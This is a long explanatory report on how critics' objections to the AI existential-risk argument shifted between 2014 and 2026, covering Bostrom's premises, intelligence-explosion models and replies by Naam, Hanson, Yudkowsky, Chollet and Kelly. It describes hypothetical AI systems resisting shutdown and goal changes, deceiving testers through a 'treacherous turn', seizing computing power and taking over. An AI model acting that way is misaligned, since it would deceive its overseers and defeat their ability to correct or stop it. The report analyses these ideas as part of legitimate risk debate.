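# How critics' main objection to the AI existential risk argument changed, 2014 to 2026

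## The argument as it stood in 2014, and what could make critics change target

The AI existential risk argument is a chain of premises concluding that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control. The best-known book-length defence of the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

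In this report, advocates are people who defend the argument, and critics are people who say one of its premises is weak, though some critics still think the risk deserves work. A critic's named weak point is the premise they say fails or has the least support. Critics have disagreed about where the argument fails, and the timing of their objections does not always match the usual account. In that account, critics first attacked the idea that AI would improve itself at runaway speed, then turned to claims about an AI's goals and values, and then to what training language models has revealed. But critics returned to the runaway-growth premise in 2022 and made it a main target again in 2026.

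### Five premises

Vold and Harris point out that Bostrom never wrote the argument out as a list. Every numbered version is therefore a reader's reconstruction, usually a critic's, of its premises and conclusion. One that roughly follows the order of his chapters has five premises.

1. Machines reach human-level general intelligence.
2. Their ability then rises very fast, far past the human level.
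3. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
4. That system's final goals are not ours.
5. Almost any final goal gives a system reasons to gain power and resources.

The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

Bostrom used "human-level intelligence" to mean common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. A program that plays chess well would also need to be able to learn other work, such as bookkeeping or running a warehouse. He was cautious about predicting when such machines would arrive, because forecasters had been placing them about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. He concluded that the pioneers had underestimated the difficulties, which leaves open how large the remaining ones are. He was more confident about what would come next, and thought AI would probably move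 past the human level without pausing, which he compared to a train passing through a station without stopping.

The second premise is the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in 1965: designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. When AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, that is recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds itself up until AI far exceeds human ability. Bostrom modelled it with a ratio, which the researcher Katja Grace set out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of her 2014 reading group on the book:

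rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes mostly from people until a point Bostrom calls crossover, when the system starts to supply most of it. Suppose the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, with *c* a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, growth is faster than exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, because each gain makes the next one harder, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The speed of the transition therefore depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes, which Bostrom estimated qualitatively. He concluded that the transition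 would likely take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

Grace broke the case for a fast transition into ten steps and said she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was the assumption that strong progress before crossover either becomes explosive by itself or means that crossover is near. She used Google as an example of weak feedback. If its search became 10 percent faster, and employees spent 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05 percent of its work time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast as the last.

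The third premise concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace (2014), summarising the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. One member of the reading group suggested the United States during its short monopoly on the atom bomb as an example. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom observed that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead would give a decisive advantage depends on the second premise. If capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains thirteen doublings and makes the project about 8,000 times as capable. Paul Christiano,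 an AI alignment researcher who wrote a dissent for the same instalment, thought that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

The fourth premise starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Being intelligent would not make it stop. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so he can grant that a truly *rational* agent would see the pointlessness of counting sand and still hold that this AI is intelligent.

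The thesis is only about what is possible, though, and the premise is about what will happen. A footnote in the 2012 paper says the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a human-respecting one. Two further claims connect the thesis to the premise. The first is Bostrom's view that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, are easier to build in than human-like values. The second is value fragility, the claim that if an AI fully pursued a goal slightly different from human values, the future would be nearly worthless. AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a blunt version, in which even an entity with "similar" values will generally create a future of virtually no value. As an example of a near miss, Bostrom's book describes an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy,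 which might finally do so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

Instrumental convergence, the fifth premise, is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive and to gain resources and power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a system that wants only to prove theorems. Money would help it buy computers and hire research assistants. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could then prove no more theorems, and a reason to resist changes to its goals, because a successor with other goals would neglect the theorems. There are exceptions, such as an agent that wants to do nothing and so has little use for resources, which is why Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals rather than all goals.

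It takes little more reasoning to get from there to extinction. John Danaher set out Bostrom's argument in numbered form on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). In his version, the last premise is that human beings consist of useful atoms and depend on many more local resources to survive. A system that had a use for those resources, and the power to take them, could therefore cause extinction without hating anyone.

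### What a sudden jump adds

The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence don't depend on how fast AI improves. Even if AI improved slowly for a century, some systems could still have alien goals and good reasons to gain power. Speed affects whether anyone could stop them, and on this point the book's argument relies on something close to a discontinuity, which is a jump in AI capability much larger than earlier progress would predict. It would be a discontinuity, for example, if the best chess programs had gained fifty rating points a year for decades and the next release gained a thousand. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes this from progress that is fast but continuous, and readers have disagreed about which of the two Bostrom assumed. The distinction matters little for decisive strategic advantage, since extremely fast progress opens a gap between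 projects much as a jump does. It matters more for two other parts of the argument.

The first claim is that people will not be able to learn by trial and error. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge sways, they build the next one stiffer. If AI ability rises over decades, early systems with bad goals do limited damage, and their developers can study them and try again. But if a system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week, developers may not get another chance after the first serious failure.

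Bostrom also claimed that an AI might hide its aims until it is strong. This was his answer to an obvious objection, that developers could test an AI in a closed environment before releasing it. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which smarter machines prove safer, and then a team whose new AI behaves better in the test environment the smarter it gets. The team releases the AI, and it strikes. He calls this the treacherous turn and summarizes it as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

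A jump in capability matters to this argument because deceiving testers takes skill. If progress is gradual, there should be a period when systems are clever enough to try deception but too clumsy to succeed, and testers would catch some of them. A jump skips that period. The story of the sponsor and the electrodes is a partial exception. The AI in that story pleases its sponsor in the intended way until it discovers a better method, so it tells no clumsy lies before then. Gradual progress weakens that version less, although a weak system that tried to use the electrodes too early would still reveal the problem.

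Danaher pointed out that if a dangerous AI and a safe one would both behave well in tests, no number of good test results can rule out the danger. He could not tell whether Bostrom accepted that consequence. A critic who accepts the treacherous turn in its strongest form therefore cannot cite the good behaviour of existing systems against the argument, but one who expects gradual progress can, because on that view failed attempts at deception should be appearing.

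People were still arguing about this in response to a later book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion), one side holds that continuous progress gives people more than one chance to solve the problem. The other side replies that an AI's abilities can rise smoothly while the outcome changes suddenly, because earlier versions could have the same plans but hide them until a later version is able to win. If that is right, gradual progress reduces the danger less than it appears to. But the reply depends on the earlier versions escaping detection, and gradual progress makes that harder.

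### Four explanations for a change of target

If critics in one year name one premise as the weakest, and critics some years later name another, at least four things could have caused the change.

Critics may have changed target because advocates changed the argument. If so, the restated argument should predate the new criticism, the new critics should cite it, and the old weak point should still be there in the 2014 book. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) gives some support to this explanation. It reported that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but kept the focus on alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match what people want. An objection to sudden jumps does little damage to that version of the argument.

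Or the critics may have picked a different text, or a different reconstruction of the same text. Published versions of the argument differ. Danaher's numbered version in Philosophical Disquisitions starts from the thesis that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it has no growth premise. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the argument with self-improvement near the bottom, as one support for the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. Vold and Harris treat an intelligence explosion as one route among several, and they conclude only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. They also use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean ability well above the human level in some relevant domains, which is far easier to grant than world domination. Bales and colleagues split the material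 into two arguments, one about power-seeking and one about rapid growth past the human level.

If a critic proved that no intelligence explosion will happen, Betz's map would lose one support, Vold and Harris would lose one route to their conclusion, and the power-seeking argument in Bales and colleagues would lose one reason to expect extremely capable systems but otherwise stand. If critics changed target because they were reading different texts, those writing in the same year should disagree about the weak point according to what they were reading, and an old target should return whenever somebody picks up a text that relies on it.

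A third possibility is that different people became critics. Economists may look first at growth, machine-learning researchers at training, and philosophers at the step from possible to likely. If so, the main objection would depend on the critic's profession, and individual critics would rarely change theirs. Two people's views provide a rough check. The writer Ramez Naam criticised the self-improvement premise in 2014 and returned to it in 2026. Grace doubted the growth premise in 2014 and by 2022 was questioning the claims about goals and values.

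Finally, critics may have changed target because of new evidence. If so, they should cite results that did not exist before, and the change should come soon after those results. Critics in different professions, reading different texts, should move in the same direction. Some should also concede a premise they used to deny; if critics only find new faults, the change looks less like a response to evidence. Evidence can test some premises more directly than others. Anyone can watch for human-level ability and measure how fast ability grows. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so no trained network could come close to refuting it, but training results can affect the further claim that bad goals are *likely*.

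These explanations can be true together, and they are sometimes hard to separate. For instance, striking results from neural networks would draw neural-network researchers into the debate, so the evidence and the people arguing about it would change in the same year. The most informative critics in such a period are those who were already arguing before the results came out, because their professions stayed the same.

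### How the eight cases qualify

Eight criticisms made between 2014 and 2026 meet three conditions. First, the criticism has a date, so readers can tell which texts and results the critic could have known. Second, the critic says explicitly which premise fails or lacks support, which excludes people who merely find the idea silly. Third, many people replied to the criticism, so the weak points of both the criticism and the argument are on record. The important details in each case are the text criticized, the weak point named, the premises the critic granted, the evidence, and the reply.

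Each condition biases the selection. Requiring an explicit premise favours philosophers and others who set out their arguments as numbered steps. Requiring many replies favours critics whom advocates already read, often people close to the advocates' own circles, and is hardest to apply to 2025 and 2026, when replies have had little time to accumulate. The selection also omits critics who wrote one dismissive newspaper column or thought the argument too weak to answer, and there may have been many of them. The eight cases can therefore establish that particular critics attacked a particular premise in a given year, and on what grounds. Surveys are better evidence of what most critics thought, which the cases cannot establish by themselves.

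## Naam and Hanson, 2014: self-improvement would not run away

Early in 2014 Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who also taught at Singularity University, published two essays on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", he argued that an AI improving its own design would gain less from each new round. He set out the mathematics in a follow-up, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye". He was responding to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a professor and novelist, rather than to Bostrom, whose book came out that summer. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and saw no reason why such minds should not build still smarter ones, in less and less time.

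The economist Robin Hanson read *Superintelligence* and objected on his blog later in 2014 that Bostrom had given no good reason to expect one project to leave the rest of the world behind.

### Naam's example

Naam began by arguing that the difficulty of interesting problems usually grows much faster than their size. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but molecules are still hard to simulate because exact solutions are impractical to compute for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size, so a molecule twice as large takes four times as long.

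He then supposed that designing minds works the same way, so that difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence of the mind being designed. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can do twice the team's design work. But that is only enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam's original wording and his verdict that it is "not escape velocity".

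The example is flawed because, by the same rule, a team at level 1 could only have designed a mind at level 1, which leaves the AI at level 2 unexplained. Gwern also noticed that an AI could always get a successor as intelligent as itself by making a copy. Naam later changed the numbers in his updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. There, the AI designs a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one a further 19 percent more intelligent, and the gains shrink until intelligence has doubled overall.

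The new numbers follow from assuming that the team at level 1 did build an AI at level 2. Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, made that assumption in the graphs he drew for Naam's second essay, where "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research. If difficulty grows as the square of the level, building a mind at level 2 takes four units of work, so the team can do four units. The AI is twice as capable as the team, so it can do eight. The square root of eight is 2.83, so the AI can build a mind at level 2.83, which is 41 percent above its own level.

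### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

The same calculation works for other assumptions about difficulty. Here each mind does work in proportion to its intelligence, and the human team always reaches level 2.

| | Difficulty grows with the square of intelligence | Difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence | Difficulty grows with the square root of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
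| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 4 | 8 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 8 | 128 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 16 | 32,768 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | none | none |

If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, returns diminish and each gain leads to a smaller one. If it grows in proportion to intelligence, returns are constant and each doubling leads to another. If it grows with the square root, returns increase, and the second AI is four times as intelligent as the first.

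The table leaves out time. Suppose returns are constant, the first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, because a smarter AI also works faster. Then the AI could go through any number of doublings within two years, until it reached some physical limit. With diminishing returns, working faster would only bring the AI to its ceiling sooner.

Naam reported that the curve leveled off under almost any assumption that difficulty rises faster than in proportion to intelligence. But this result also assumes that each AI can do only a fixed amount of work and has to design its successor from scratch. If AIs can keep working and build on what they already have, the curve no longer levels off. For example, if reaching level *I* takes *I*² units of work in total, the next small step takes 2*I* units of work per unit of intelligence gained, so difficulty rises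 in proportion to *I*. In that case, Bostrom's equation gives linear growth, which continues indefinitely. Gwern similarly objected that Naam had held computing power fixed, although a capable AI could get more.

So the example doesn't establish a ceiling. It still supports Naam's main claim, because linear growth is not an explosion, and if difficulty rose with the cube of intelligence, growth would slow over time.

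Naam had only analogies to show that designing minds is that hard. He thought the difficulty might even be exponential, as it is for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Gwern answered that exponential difficulty applies to finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which hardly anybody needs to do. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. This weakens the analogy, though it doesn't show that better minds are easy to design.

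Gwern also doubted that small gains in ability have small effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. With that gap, Komodo would win about 94 percent of single games but about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, because a modest advantage adds up over several games. If the same is true outside chess, an AI that stopped improving at four times the ability of its builders could still be extremely dangerous.

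### Companies that already improve themselves

Naam's second argument was that corporations, which he considered far more intelligent than any human, already work on making themselves smarter. His favourite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran the software for designing the next generation. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

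Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered a version of this in 2008. *Sustained Strong Recursion* addresses the claim that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he knew, the speed and price of computing did not hold back Intel's engineers. He added that faster chips did not make the engineers smarter, so improvements in chips mostly did not feed back into chip design.

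This is a good answer about what happens once AI does all the design work, but a weaker one about the years before that, when people still do some of it. Intel looks like a fair model of those years, and people's share of the work would limit how fast the design work goes.

Naam also concluded from the comparison that the first AI smarter than a human would not be smarter than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work had made it possible, including those who worked out the metallurgy and photolithography (printing circuits onto chips). He expected such an AI to get job offers from companies like Intel, not to take over the world.

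William Hertling, another science fiction writer, replied within weeks in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff, and added that an AI would be slow to test improvements to itself. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers to run and tries 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two of testing, trying them one at a time takes 1.4 years, and the AI needs too many computers to try many at once.

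But Hertling thought Naam had overlooked copying. If Moore's law continued, the same AI would need only 100 computers ten years later and a single computer ten years after that. People would then share the planet with a civilization of AIs that thought faster than they did and had different motives. This scenario depends on the large assumption that hardware prices would fall for twenty more years, but it doesn't require the AI to improve itself. The danger could therefore remain even if Naam was right about returns.

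Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a reason to worry about AI self-improvement even if it doesn't cause an explosion. Self-improvement that only sped up progress by some multiple would probably still speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, and leave society less time to respond.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson's objection is separate from Naam's and would hold even if returns to self-improvement were increasing. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that the economy would grow much faster as a result. But he could not accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts with a machine weaker than one person with ordinary tools, and within weeks has one strong enough to take over the world.

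Hanson described a mind as a large collection of modules, each good at some part of some task. On this view, "intelligence" is just a name for having many good modules, and there is no one place to improve it. To innovate better than everyone else across the board, a system would need better versions of thousands of modules. The rest of the world is also trying to write better software, and if good software makes it easier to write more good software, outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project building the system. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would have nothing to sell, and so less money to grow with.

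Hanson thought Bostrom's scenario required extremely fast growth. For example, a project with a thousandth of the world's ability to improve software would have to double that ability about ten times to match the rest of the world, even if no one else improved. To do that in four weeks, it would have to double about every three days.

Hanson compared this with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions, in thousands of places.

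Hanson had argued much of this in late 2008, in a blog debate that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, sells almost nothing, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

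The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that did that. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because useful tools also take "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

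Engelbart is only one case, and he had human engineers. Hanson also cited broader evidence in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that research on innovation finds mostly small steps with an occasional larger one, and that no academic field advances in big jumps, as measured by citations. But his own history includes an exception, since he noted in 2008 that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking between groups. His case against a single winner therefore depends partly on AI projects continuing to leak information to each other.

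### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, and added some of his own. The most important was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson said he wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky also partly answered the point about leaks. An AI that seized all the poorly defended computing power on the internet might then defend it against other AIs, and rivals can't copy hardware held by someone else.

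According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other things should either stall or explode when it is turned on itself, and is very unlikely to settle at the pace of human progress.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the reasoning more carefully. He identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the central unknown, and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every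 tenth of a second. The example shows only that a small difference near a threshold can change the outcome completely, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy.

He then described three possibilities for AI. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out, as in Naam's revised example, where the gains are 41, 19 and 9 percent, each roughly half of the one before. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy, but each system contributes only a small part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1, one AI can rewrite its software, or buy or steal more hardware, and improve enormously before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

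Yudkowsky favoured the last of these, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain does not seem to have become drastically harder. People have also never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves bigger or faster brains. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

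The evolutionary evidence counts against the steepest versions of Naam's assumption. But natural selection is a very different process from engineering, and Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that his summary was "incredibly oversimplified". Hanson read the same history differently, writing in 2014 that human mental modules are not very different from those of other primates, and that humans pulled ahead because the differences were enough to let them pass innovations on to each other. If he is right, the human takeover is an example of many minds sharing discoveries, which is closer to his picture of AI than to Yudkowsky's.

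Neither side had direct evidence about AI. Yudkowsky presented his paper as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its curve and say which historical observations would refute it. They needed to know roughly what *The AI explosion might never happen* describes as the returns to software research. Above a certain level of returns, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips, and below that level each comes later. In 2014 no AI did enough AI research for anyone to measure this, and the question was still open when the philosopher David Thorstad addressed it in 2022 and when Naam returned to it in 2026.

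### The premises they left alone

Both critics thought human-level AI was possible. In the Gizmodo dialogue *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, Naam said he was completely convinced that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but he believed it was much harder than enthusiasts thought. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Both therefore doubted that the danger was near.

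Naam came closest to addressing the premise about goals when he asked why any company would build an AI with a will of its own. He argued that nobody wants a self-driving car that refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods, and that a sentient one would bring moral problems investors would rather avoid. Hertling replied that a useful customer-service system already has to pursue goals and find flexible ways of meeting them. Naam's doubt was about what companies would choose to build, and he framed it in terms of sentience. It does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is only a claim about which minds are possible.

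Hanson praised Bostrom's analysis of what an intelligence explosion would mean and how people might respond to one, but objected that Bostrom had assumed the explosion instead of arguing for it. He set aside one route, copying human brains into computers, because a brain simulation that almost works is nearly useless and one that finally works could bring a sudden gain.

Neither Naam nor Hanson questioned instrumental convergence or gave a reason to think an AI's goals would be good. But if Hanson was right, the goals of any single AI would matter less, because rival firms and other AIs would limit what it could do.

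## Chollet and Kelly, 2017: intelligence is not a single quantity

Naam and Hanson doubted that AI would improve itself at runaway speed. In 2017 two other critics questioned whether intelligence is a single quantity that could grow that way. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in April. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" late in the year.

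Kelly (2017) criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, particularly its depiction of intelligence as a line that runs from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. Such a line depends on scalar intelligence, the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked and which can rise without limit. Chollet criticized the idea of a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's 1998 term for a first AI slightly better than people at general problem solving that then designs better AIs.

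Both critics treated three independent claims as one. They said that intelligence has many dimensions, that it has a ceiling, and that nobody can raise it by design alone, without experiments, data and a surrounding culture. The 2014 argument depends much more on some of these claims being false than on others.

### Chollet's four steps

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in December 2017 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes the essay passage by passage. In the quoted passages, Chollet first denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that a Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a new human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it would have built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes on a moving head.

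Chollet then argued that surroundings limit what a brain can do. Children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and no writing. If a better brain were enough, he argued, people with extraordinary IQs would be solving the great open problems and taking over the world, but they are not.

From this he concluded that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other products of culture. He thought no individual could build an AI smarter than a person, although civilization might eventually. He expected those AIs to be no better than individual people at building something greater than themselves.

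Chollet's last argument was that civilization already improves itself, so people can observe how fast self-improvement happens. Scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, yet Chollet thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this steady pace to bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Naam had made a similar point about Intel, and Chollet extended it to science as a whole.

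### Many dimensions

Kelly asked readers to rank the intelligence of eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a measure for ranking them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. Kelly thought each AI would also have its own mixture of strengths, and he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

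Chollet supported the same conclusion with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, a third flip that follows two heads is as likely to be tails as heads, so the rule "expect more of the same" does no better than its opposite.

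In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". The theorem covers "all possible problems", almost all of which are noise with no pattern to find, but the world we live in is full of patterns.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a coin that may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next flip is heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This gives 3/4 after two heads, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone using the rule will learn the bias of any coin, and will do only slightly worse than a 50-50 guesser if the coin is fair. A person is more general still. Someone shown heads, tails, tails over and over soon predicts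 every flip, while the rule only gives a probability of heads that approaches one third.

So some methods are more general than others, provided the problems come from a world with patterns. The theorem is true, but it limits AI no more than it limits humans, whose brains evolved on Earth but also worked on the Moon. Chollet still has a point that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings before it can do much in them. How much it needs is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't help answer.

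Kelly's conclusion has a different flaw, which *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than the post's author, because each is better at every one of those skills. Similarly, "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning if a machine is better than humans at every mental skill, and becomes unclear only if each is better at some of them.

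Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already allows for many dimensions, since it requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this definition in order to criticise it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They think such a system is unlikely and expect AI to stay strange, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. But the 2014 argument can hold even if they are right, because an AI that was hopeless at reading facial expressions could still be dangerous if it was good enough at planning, hacking and persuasion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves repeat a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who wait for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

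The growth premise is more vulnerable to this objection. Bostrom's equation contains a quantity *I* for intelligence, and intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be measured on a scale with equal steps. A correct ranking of minds would not be enough. If *I* grows exponentially, log *I* grows linearly, and since both put minds in the same order, the ranking gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Chollet's claim that science advances linearly has the same weakness. So does Yudkowsky's reply that world GDP has grown exponentially, since GDP doesn't measure problem-solving ability.

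The danger in Bostrom's scenario, though, is that only weeks or months might separate an AI that can do its developers' work from one that nobody can stop. That interval doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, so advocates can state the premise in calendar time without treating intelligence as a single quantity.

### A ceiling

Kelly also asked what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. He reasoned that intelligence is probably finite, because every other physical quantity seems to be, and that the limit might be only slightly above the human level.

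The 2014 argument allows for a limit on intelligence, provided the limit is high enough for an AI to overpower people. Yudkowsky calls the inference that a limited AI must be safe "bounded, therefore harmless", and points out that a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

That leaves the possibility that the ceiling is very close. Chollet's evidence for something like this was that people with very high IQs have had only modest success. Aaronson named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all much the same, and that Einstein's was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. The differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what a different kind of mind could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but humans have reached the Moon.

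Yudkowsky also used the recent example of AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo had learned from a large store of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. This shows that the best human players were well below the limit in Go. But a Go program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and the rules determine exactly who won, so the example may be weak evidence about the limits of scientific or political skill.

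Of the three claims, the ceiling on intelligence weakens the risk argument least, because many minds could still work quickly even if none could be much better than a human one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who commented on Chollet's essay after reading Aaronson's post, thought that simulating a larger, faster population of average humans would accelerate scientific discovery.

### Improvement by thought alone

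Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody can cure cancer just by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data and new experiments on living cells take time. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Inventing new kinds of minds, he argued, also takes data and trial and error. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science significantly, but not that the results would be instant.

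This claim and Chollet's about culture and bottlenecks challenge the 2014 argument most, because a transition lasting days or months leaves little time for experiments. AI research is more likely to progress quickly than biology because most of its experiments run on computers, but they still take time and computing power.

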